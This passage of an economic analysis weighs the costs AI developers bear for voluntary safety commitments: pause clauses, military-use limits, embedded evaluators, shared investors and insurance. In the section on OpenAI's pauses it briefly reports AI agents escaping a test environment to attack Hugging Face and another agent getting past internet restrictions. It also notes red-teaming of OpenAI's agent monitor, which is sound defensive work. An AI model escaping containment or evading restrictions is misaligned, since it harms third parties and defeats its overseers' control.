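| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
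| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay cover only highly capable models, which are roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive price or that double the pace of AI progress. The promises also leave out what may be the most common difficult case, in which Anthropic is about level with a competitor whose safeguards are poor. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

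Anthropic's promise to delay when every competitor is careful resembles the strict rule in the Hamburg experiment, where an agreement bound nobody unless all four players joined. The condition protects Anthropic from delaying alone, but a single careless competitor releases it from the promise. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether every competitor is careful.

Anthropic's other plans, such as keeping its classifiers and publishing reports on the risks of its models, don't depend on competitors. The policy lists these plans beside what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the gap between the two lists roughly shows what it won't commit to alone. For example, if a model could stand in for the few specialists able to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to protect it at least as well as its current models, across more kinds of use.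 It thinks the industry should go further and protect such a model well enough that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to steal it or get round its safeguards.

OpenAI introduced a conditional clause ten months before Anthropic did. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

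Under this clause, the adopter could move towards the non-adopter's position. The same thing seemed to happen in the race experiment, where players tended to choose unsafe development after their opponents had.

While Anthropic's unconditional promise was in force, several competitors wrote conditions for halting development into their own frameworks, but they have not always applied their rules strictly. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives examples collected by the Midas Project, a campaign group. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to that model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that, in Gallagher's view, its framework required. OpenAI replied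 that the wording was ambiguous.

Legislation later imposed part of the cost on competitors. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Gallagher points out that the two American laws require developers to publish and follow a framework but let them write it themselves. A competitor can therefore comply without promising to pause.

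The old promise may have burdened Anthropic even without a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it. On 10 February, two weeks before the new version of the policy, Anthropic had judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but warned that this was becoming hard to establish with confidence. The timing suggests that the promise was about to become more burdensome. Still, the rule Anthropic described for that threshold required a written case about the model's risks, which is a much smaller burden than a pause.

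If customers had been paying extra for the unconditional promise, some should have left or asked for lower prices once it was gone. In the spring, Gallagher put Anthropic's annualized revenue at close to $20 billion. Mowshowitz cites press reports that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. New models and rising demand could easily hide a small loss of customers, but a large one seems unlikely.

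### Limits on military use

In the same week that it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic kept a different commitment by refusing to let the American military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The federal government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors. Anthropic challenged the government in court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately.

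Government contracts made up less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. If that share held in the first half of 2026, losing all of them would have cost the company under $163 million in those six months. Delaying a new model by one month would cost more, at $230 million in the rough calculation for a developer of similar size. A developer that sold mainly to governments could hardly have afforded the same refusal.

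The designation could have done far more damage than the lost contracts. A contractor that had built its software on Claude might have had to switch models to keep its military work, and would then have borne part of the cost of Anthropic's decision. Winning in court could remove the designation, but it wouldn't bring back a contractor that had already switched to a competitor's model.

It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic made up the loss elsewhere. Some people may have chosen Claude because of the refusal. But Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45 per cent, or roughly $5.2 billion, between the second and third quarters of 2026, and a gain or loss of $100 million would be too small to detect in a change of that size. Comparing Anthropic's sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work would be more informative.

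OpenAI's agreement shows that a competitor was willing to do military work, but not how much of Anthropic's former business OpenAI took. The dispute also gave rivals a reason not to take on the same cost, because a very large customer insisted on fewer safeguards and punished the supplier that refused.

Nothing so far connects the export restrictions of June 2026 to a voluntary commitment, so any sales Anthropic lost because of them don't count as a cost of such a commitment.

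### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to Holland & Knight, a law firm, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next two months OpenAI stopped several kinds of work:

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
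|---|---|
| Work on its coming model Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Until the work met them |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to prepare models for release | Two weeks in August |
| Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models, after an agent got past internet restrictions in September | Until it had more safeguards |
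| The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October | Still held back in mid-November |

OpenAI would have borne some of these costs without a voluntary commitment. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has to fix its security anyway, if only to avoid lawsuits. But OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for any model with "critical" capabilities, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore seems to have paused at least some of the work on Astra to keep that commitment.

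Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August a significant number of research projects on Astra and cybersecurity were waiting to meet the tougher standard. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes".

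In Gan's model, a two-week pause in all of OpenAI's work would have lowered its chance of winning the prize against two equal competitors only slightly, from 33.3 to 32.5 per cent. The real setback was probably smaller, because other research continued. Holding back a finished model for more than a month is more serious, since competitors can sell theirs in the meantime.

Neither Anthropic nor Google waited for OpenAI. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon about a week later, with restricted access at first. These launches weren't a response to OpenAI's decision, since both companies must have been preparing the models well before they knew of it.

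Third-quarter sales do not suggest that the August pauses led customers to move to Anthropic. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI. He attributed this to weaker models, concerns about how Anthropic retained Fable users' data, and the quality of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in early September. The pauses mostly delayed future models, so any loss of customers would come later. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to do much better in the fourth quarter because Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. If that happens, it will be hard to distinguish customers who moved because Opus 5.5 was good from those who would have stayed with OpenAI if GPT-6.1 Astra had come out on time.

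OpenAI's investors and customers shared the burden. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that the company put off selling its shares to the public this year while it continued its safety work, so investors had to wait longer for a chance to sell. Customers who wanted GPT-6.1 Astra also had to wait.

No competitor is known to have agreed to match these delays. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that safety measures had "significant costs" and that slower progress would be worth them. Earlier, on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, but Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own.

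An agreement to slow down together would be legally risky. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an American court might see it as competitors agreeing to limit output, and some agreements of that kind are illegal whatever their purpose. It would be safer for companies to invest jointly in safety research and each set their own schedule, but then any company that chose to wait would bear the cost of its delay.

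Amodei suggested that the government could waive antitrust rules for this purpose. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would then decide how fast everyone could develop AI. Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest in the matter, but the models of raising rivals' costs give his concern some support. Leading developers may be able to withstand a slowdown that a smaller one could not.

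OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, acknowledged that the company's new requirements slow down its releases. OpenAI had good reason to emphasise this, because California sued it at about the same time, alleging that its culture put growth ahead of safety.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay also drew the most direct response from a competitor in any of these cases. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. As Holland & Knight point out, a company can grant this access without coordinating with competitors, so it avoids the antitrust problem that a joint slowdown would raise.

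Anthropic acted on the promise about a month later. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR received roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI had signed agreements with METR; with Apollo Research and Transluce, which also evaluate AI models; and with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside them.

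Apollo Research's team at OpenAI is the same size as METR's at Anthropic, but it works under tighter conditions:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Anthropic promised ongoing access | Four months |
| Access | Internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems needed for agreed questions |
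| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff only, unless OpenAI is told first |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Use of what staff say | No special rule reported | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |

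Apollo Research stresses in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the limits on its work, which would at least let readers judge how much its reports leave out. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an even shorter, six-week arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

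OpenAI has so far only partly matched Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. They also fall short of what Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) recommended in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* a few days after he made it: continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. The six-week pilot is not continuous, though OpenAI describes it as a first phase.

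Even this partial match may not be due to Anthropic. Altman's promise was a direct reply to Amodei, but it came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements also support its commitments under the White House accord. The agreements' terms are closer to the accord's external audit than to the access Altman promised.

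Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, which commits them to some form of independent evaluation but doesn't require them to let evaluators work inside the company or talk freely to its staff. Google and Meta had also joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the pilot took place half a year before Amodei's promise, so their participation can't have been a response to it. Neither the accord nor the pilot is evidence that these three companies matched Anthropic on embedded evaluators.

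The direct cost of hosting evaluators is small, and the adopter may not pay all of it. According to METR's *Featured Research* page, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and free use of their models. If that also applies to the six people at Anthropic, METR's funders pay their salaries. At an assumed $1 million each, those salaries would total $6 million a year, less than Anthropic's revenue for a single hour in the third quarter. Anthropic still provides the offices and equipment, and its staff spend time answering questions.

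Developers that host evaluators also get useful work in return. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, which OpenAI could then fix. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for the company's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. These benefits make it easier for a developer to host evaluators even if no customer pays more for it.

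The more serious burden is the risk to trade secrets. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. A leak would hurt Anthropic and help its competitors, much as losing a customer does.

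METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company how far the other has got, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. But the METR team at Anthropic can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, so OpenAI will learn only what METR publishes.

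## What ownership records and stock prices show about shared investors

Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Anthropic gives up sales for safety and OpenAI wins them, these investors lose less than those who own shares only in Anthropic, and some may gain. This pools the cost, but it changes a developer's behavior only if the investors want more safety spending and have some way to get it.

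### Who has money in more than one developer

The most precise figures come from Anthropic's prospectus (or S-1), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and amended it several times in November. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports from one amendment that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of Anthropic after the sale and Google 13.7 per cent. Google's stake had been about 14 per cent in June, when Fortune (2026) reported that a contract capped it at 15 per cent. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can convert into shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.8 per cent, but Amazon chose to keep its ownership capped for now.

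According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and receives a share of its revenue until 2030. In late 2025, Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia committed $10 billion. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Amazon and Nvidia would invest in it too.

| Investor | Anthropic | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% (November 2026) | Up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI (February 2026) |
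| Alphabet | 13.7% (November 2026) | Owns Google, which makes Gemini |
| Microsoft | $5 billion committed (late 2025), more shares bought in November 2026 | About 27% of OpenAI (2026) |
| Nvidia | $10 billion committed (late 2025), more shares bought in November 2026 | $30 billion promised to OpenAI (February 2026); invested in xAI (December 2024) |
| Sequoia Capital, a venture fund | About $3 billion (2026, from press reports) | Invested in xAI (December 2024) |
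| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor | Invested in February 2026, amount not published | Invested in xAI (December 2024) |

The list is incomplete. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the prospectus doesn't name most investors holding less than 5 per cent, so figures for venture and sovereign funds' stakes usually come from press reports. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, for example, has reportedly put about $4.5 billion into Anthropic.

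Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November spread its ownership much more widely. Funds that track MSCI indexes had to buy the shares on 30 November, and many of them already owned Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. A pension saver may now own small stakes in several competing developers without having chosen any of them.

The fund in the economic examples owned the same percentage of every developer, but the big technology companies do not. Suppose a customer worth $100 million a year in profit leaves Anthropic because a classifier keeps refusing its requests. If the customer moves to Gemini, Alphabet gains $100 million and loses only $13.7 million through its Anthropic stake. If the customer moves to OpenAI, Microsoft's share of the gain is about $27 million, probably far more than its share of Anthropic's loss. Alphabet and Microsoft would both do better if Anthropic alone used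 the classifier than if Google and OpenAI had to use one too.

If an accident ruined the whole industry, Alphabet would lose its Anthropic stake as well as its own AI business. But at the prices Anthropic was seeking in mid-November, that stake was worth only about 4 per cent of Alphabet's market value, so it adds little to the reasons Alphabet already has to be careful with Gemini.

### Large stakes with no votes

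Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range At $70-$78 Per Share; Launches Roadshow* (2026) reports that the $26 billion of new shares that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other technology companies agreed to buy alongside the public offering also carry no votes. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose share has no financial value, elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

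If influence comes from votes, Amazon and Google have none at Anthropic, despite investing billions. The founders could still choose to spend heavily on safety, and the trust's directors could support them, but neither would be acting for a common owner. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trust will focus on safety. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

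Investors can influence a developer through business ties as well as votes. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power, and in 2025 they handled 47 per cent of its sales through their cloud services. They kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales, according to a calculation in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that its reliance on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing power. A supplier in that position could demand better safeguards, but it could also press for an earlier release because it earns fees when Anthropic's models sell.

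Because they collect these fees as resellers, Amazon and Google would bear a little of the cost of delay even if they owned no Anthropic shares. The earlier estimate of a month's delay assumed $270 million in lost revenue. If 47 per cent of that would have passed through the two companies, they would together lose about $20 million in fees.

Competitors can also benefit from Anthropic's success as its suppliers. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic slowed down so much that it could no longer pay, this rival would lose a major customer. But a short delay wouldn't cost SpaceX anything as long as Anthropic kept paying.

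A limited search found no case in which an investor with stakes in several developers demanded more safety spending from any of them or compensated one for a delay. The closest example was a statement by Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter co-led Anthropic's last private funding round. After Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September, Gerstner wrote that Anthropic would still go public and that "the market knows how to price risk", according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* But he was defending the share sale and didn't offer to accept a lower return.

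The technology companies that bought the $26 billion of new shares also paid the same price as the public, so Anthropic got no premium from them for its safety commitments. Amodei's call evidently didn't put them off. aicentral asserts that the cross-holdings "align incentives" among developers even without an agreement, but it gives no example of a developer that changed its behaviour as a result. The unequal stakes suggest that the investors' interests often differ.

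### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's October prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages (28 per cent) to business risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, used 38 of 277 pages (14 per cent). The difference is weak evidence of how much either company spends on safety, partly because SpaceX's prospectus also had to cover rockets and satellites. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that once the regulator has signed off on such disclosures, they limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes.

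Anthropic did not tell investors how much its safety work costs. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, it called the work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, but Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* found no figure. Anthropic had separately said that safety took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July. The figure is useful, but it covers only one week, leaves out staff, security and lost sales, and depends on which projects Anthropic counts as safety.

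Anthropic named a possible cost that developers rarely discuss. If the company discovers a dangerous ability in a model after release, it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). A customer that had built software on that model would bear part of this cost, because it would have to test its software again or move to another model.

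Anthropic told investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy and safe AI systems, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. In effect, it predicts that it will recover these costs, but it also said the returns were unclear. A company with evidence that customers paid more for its safeguards would have strong reason to include that evidence in a prospectus.

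Anthropic wrote that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of competitors without "similar constraints", in a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. This suggests that the earlier estimate of the cost of a month's delay, in which a new model raised revenue by only 10 per cent, may be too low. A late model would still not cost Anthropic four-fifths of its sales, because many customers would keep using the older one for a while.

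Anthropic also warned that the wider industry may not adopt measures similar to its own, which would leave risks that its approach can't fully remove, according to NDTV Profit. Even if its own models did no harm, Anthropic wrote, "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. So an investor who buys Anthropic shares pays for Anthropic's precautions and is still exposed to an accident at OpenAI or xAI.

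### Slowing down alone after all

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own, but the company's actions are less clear-cut. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had recently delayed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. On listing day, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", in a message quoted by Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. On 30 November he announced that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November.

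Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, argues that Anthropic had already disclosed this delay to investors as a risk and was now presenting it as leadership on safety. It also points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. Both criticisms seem fair. But a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Anthropic probably did postpone something, without a matching promise from any competitor. It kept releasing finished models in the meantime, which limited the delay's effect on current sales.

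The announcement also included a smaller restriction. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives some idea of how much more delay Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

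### Why Anthropic's share price reveals little so far

If investors valued safety commitments, an adopter could raise money more cheaply and recover some of its costs. Anthropic raised money easily in its IPO. It sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. Including the private sale, the company and its founders took in more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But its revenue in the first half of 2026 was also 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and the share price can't show how much buyers would have paid for the same growth without the safety commitments.

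SpaceX's shares also rose on their first day, opening at $150, 11 per cent above their offer price of $135. Anthropic's opened 34 per cent above theirs. The difference depends as much on the banks' choice of offer price as on investors' enthusiasm, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a reward for safety.

An event study is a better tool because it separates the effect of one piece of news from movements in the whole market. Suppose a company's shares usually rise by 1.5 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day of an announcement and the shares rise by 7 per cent, the part that the market's rise doesn't explain (the abnormal return) is 5.5 per cent. Researchers normally estimate the usual relationship from months of earlier trading.

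Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day it announced the six-week delay. They had traded on only six earlier days, too few to estimate how they usually move with the market, and index funds were also buying them that day because of MSCI. Even with years of data, the cost of the delay would be hard to detect in the share price. If the model comes out six weeks late, the earlier estimate implies a loss of $300 million to $700 million, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the value of a company worth over $1 trillion.

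News that affects every developer might be easier to detect in stock prices. AI shares fell sharply in September after Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. *Anthropic eyes $1.4 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) attributes a later fall partly to expectations of stricter oversight. Investors may have expected the whole sector to bear the cost of some version of the developers' promises. But this explanation is a guess, because the September call came soon after a series of accidents and the later fall coincided with worries about debt and high interest rates.

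### How one firm's accident affects its competitors' shares

Older industries offer better data. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* (1983), Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis compared the share returns of American electricity companies around the accident. Companies with nuclear plants, including those with no connection to the damaged reactor, lost more than companies without them.

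Anthropic warned its investors about this pattern. An investor with shares in several nuclear companies lost money on all of them because of a failure at one, so they had reason to want good safety at every plant. But shared reputation may explain only part of the loss. Investors could also have learned that reactors were more dangerous than they had thought, or expected regulators to demand expensive changes at every plant, in which case the share prices partly reflected costs that the law would make every company bear.

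A voluntary programme might reduce this kind of damage. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary safety and environmental programme, in 1988. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Michael Barnett and Andrew King found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. If the programme caused the change, its members' spending protected the value of the whole industry.

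The evidence for that is suggestive but not conclusive, because other things changed at about the same time. In 1986, for example, Congress began requiring companies to publicly disclose their releases of toxic chemicals. Investors who already knew which companies handled dangerous substances may have learned less from a competitor's accident. A better reputation with investors also doesn't prove that the plants became safer.

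Michael Lenox's 2006 paper, *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, compared the market values of chemical companies inside and outside the Responsible Care programme. He found that the industry gained financially from the programme, and that companies outside it benefited at least as much as members. This looks like free-riding, because only members had to meet the programme's requirements.

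An investor who owns shares in both members and non-members would gain from both, and could be content for only some companies to pay. But the companies that joined differed from those that stayed out, and those differences could explain part of what Lenox found.

No comparable study exists for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time, and AI is only part of the business at Google, Meta and SpaceX. The next serious accident at a competitor will be the first chance to see what happens to Anthropic's share price.

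### Common owners and airline fares

The best-known evidence that common owners change what companies do comes from American airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few fund managers. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu examined ticket prices from 2001 to 2014 in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They estimated that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than they would have been with separate owners.

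Their measure of common ownership on a route multiplies the market shares of each pair of airlines by the weight one gives the other's profit, then adds up the results. The weight depends on who owns and controls each airline. Suppose two airlines each have half of a route's passengers, and each counts a dollar of the other's profit as 50 cents. The pair is counted once in each direction, so the measure is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If one airline grows to 80 per cent of the route, the measure falls to 0.16 even though ownership has not changed.

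This makes the result hard to interpret, because an airline's market share depends on its fares. *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), by Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, re-examined the evidence and found that the link with fares came from the market shares in the measure, not from ownership or control. The results also depended on assumptions about who controls an airline during bankruptcy, and several large airlines went bankrupt in those years. *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, an earlier paper by Pauline Kennedy and three colleagues, also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

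Azar, Schmalz and Tecu had anticipated part of this objection. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival fund manager, Barclays Global Investors, which combined the two firms' airline holdings for reasons unrelated to fares. They found that fares rose there too, and they have defended their conclusions. It is still disputed whether common owners can change even something as simple as a price.

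Shared investors would probably find it harder to influence AI safety than airline competition. If airlines compete less, all of their shareholders can gain, including those who own only one airline. But if an AI safety measure costs Alder half its profit, shareholders who own only Alder lose money for the benefit of people who own its rivals. The airlines' shared investors also had votes, which Amazon and Google lack at Anthropic.

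Index funds have votes in the listed developers, but rarely enough to win. Founders control most of the votes at Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta, Musk controls SpaceX, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. A fund with shares in all the listed developers would bear only a small part of the loss if one of them held back a model, but it couldn't make the others do the same unless their founders agreed.

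## Insurance policies and purchase contracts

Amazon and Google can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but an insurer or a large customer can require safeguards without any votes by making them a condition of its contract. So far, many insurers have instead asked for the right to stop covering AI altogether.

### Exclusions that treat every model alike

By November 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's wording would exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form.

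State regulators have mostly approved insurers' requests to exclude AI risks. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that they approved more than 80 per cent of those from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insurers could copy standard wording published in July 2025 by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for much of the American industry. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance.

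An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may still leave it out of its policies. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG said at first that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. In July 2026, one of the people who wrote the ISO forms told Insurance Journal (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Customers may also resist exclusions. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers it would recommend that its clients look elsewhere if a policy excluded AI.

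ISO's broadest form excludes injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, however carefully the developer tested the model. A builder who uses Alder's audited model for a cost estimate loses the same cover as one who uses Birch's unaudited model. Alder therefore recovers none of what it spent on the audit, and both developers' customers carry more risk.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, expects a better result. She argues that if businesses can't insure against AI's mistakes, they will favour developers with clear safety standards. That seems plausible for mistakes that cost the customer money, such as a chatbot inventing a discount. But customers might instead use less AI, which would hurt both Alder and Birch.

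### How little cover developers can buy

In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was then paying $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it.

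Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, also warns that a catastrophic accident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. It adds that the company may not find cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but that they can't price a fault in a widely used model.

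A limited search found no insurer that charges frontier developers different premiums according to their safety frameworks. Insurance contracts are private, so such pricing could exist unreported. Before covering a model, insurers often run simulations to estimate how likely it is to make errors, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. But a model's error rate doesn't show whether its developer would withhold a dangerous model.

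Even a generous discount would be worth little at today's limits. Suppose a developer pays $15 million a year for $300 million of cover, a rate of 5 per cent, and the insurer takes 30 per cent off for good controls. The developer would save $4.5 million a year. In the earlier estimate, a classifier with a 1 per cent overhead cost $24 million over six months, or $48 million a year. The discount would cover less than a tenth of that annual cost, and 2 per cent of the cost of delaying a model by a month. To pay for the classifier through the discount, the developer would need about $3.2 billion of cover at the same rates.

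The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, argues in its report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the report, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry regard warnings like the report's as part of a campaign to sell new policies.

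### A certificate that comes with insurance

AIUC has also written AIUC-1, a safety and security standard for AI agents. To certify a company's agent, AIUC tests it against thousands of simulated attacks and failures, and an accredited auditor, such as Schellman (2026), collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC issues the certificate and then retests the agent every three months.

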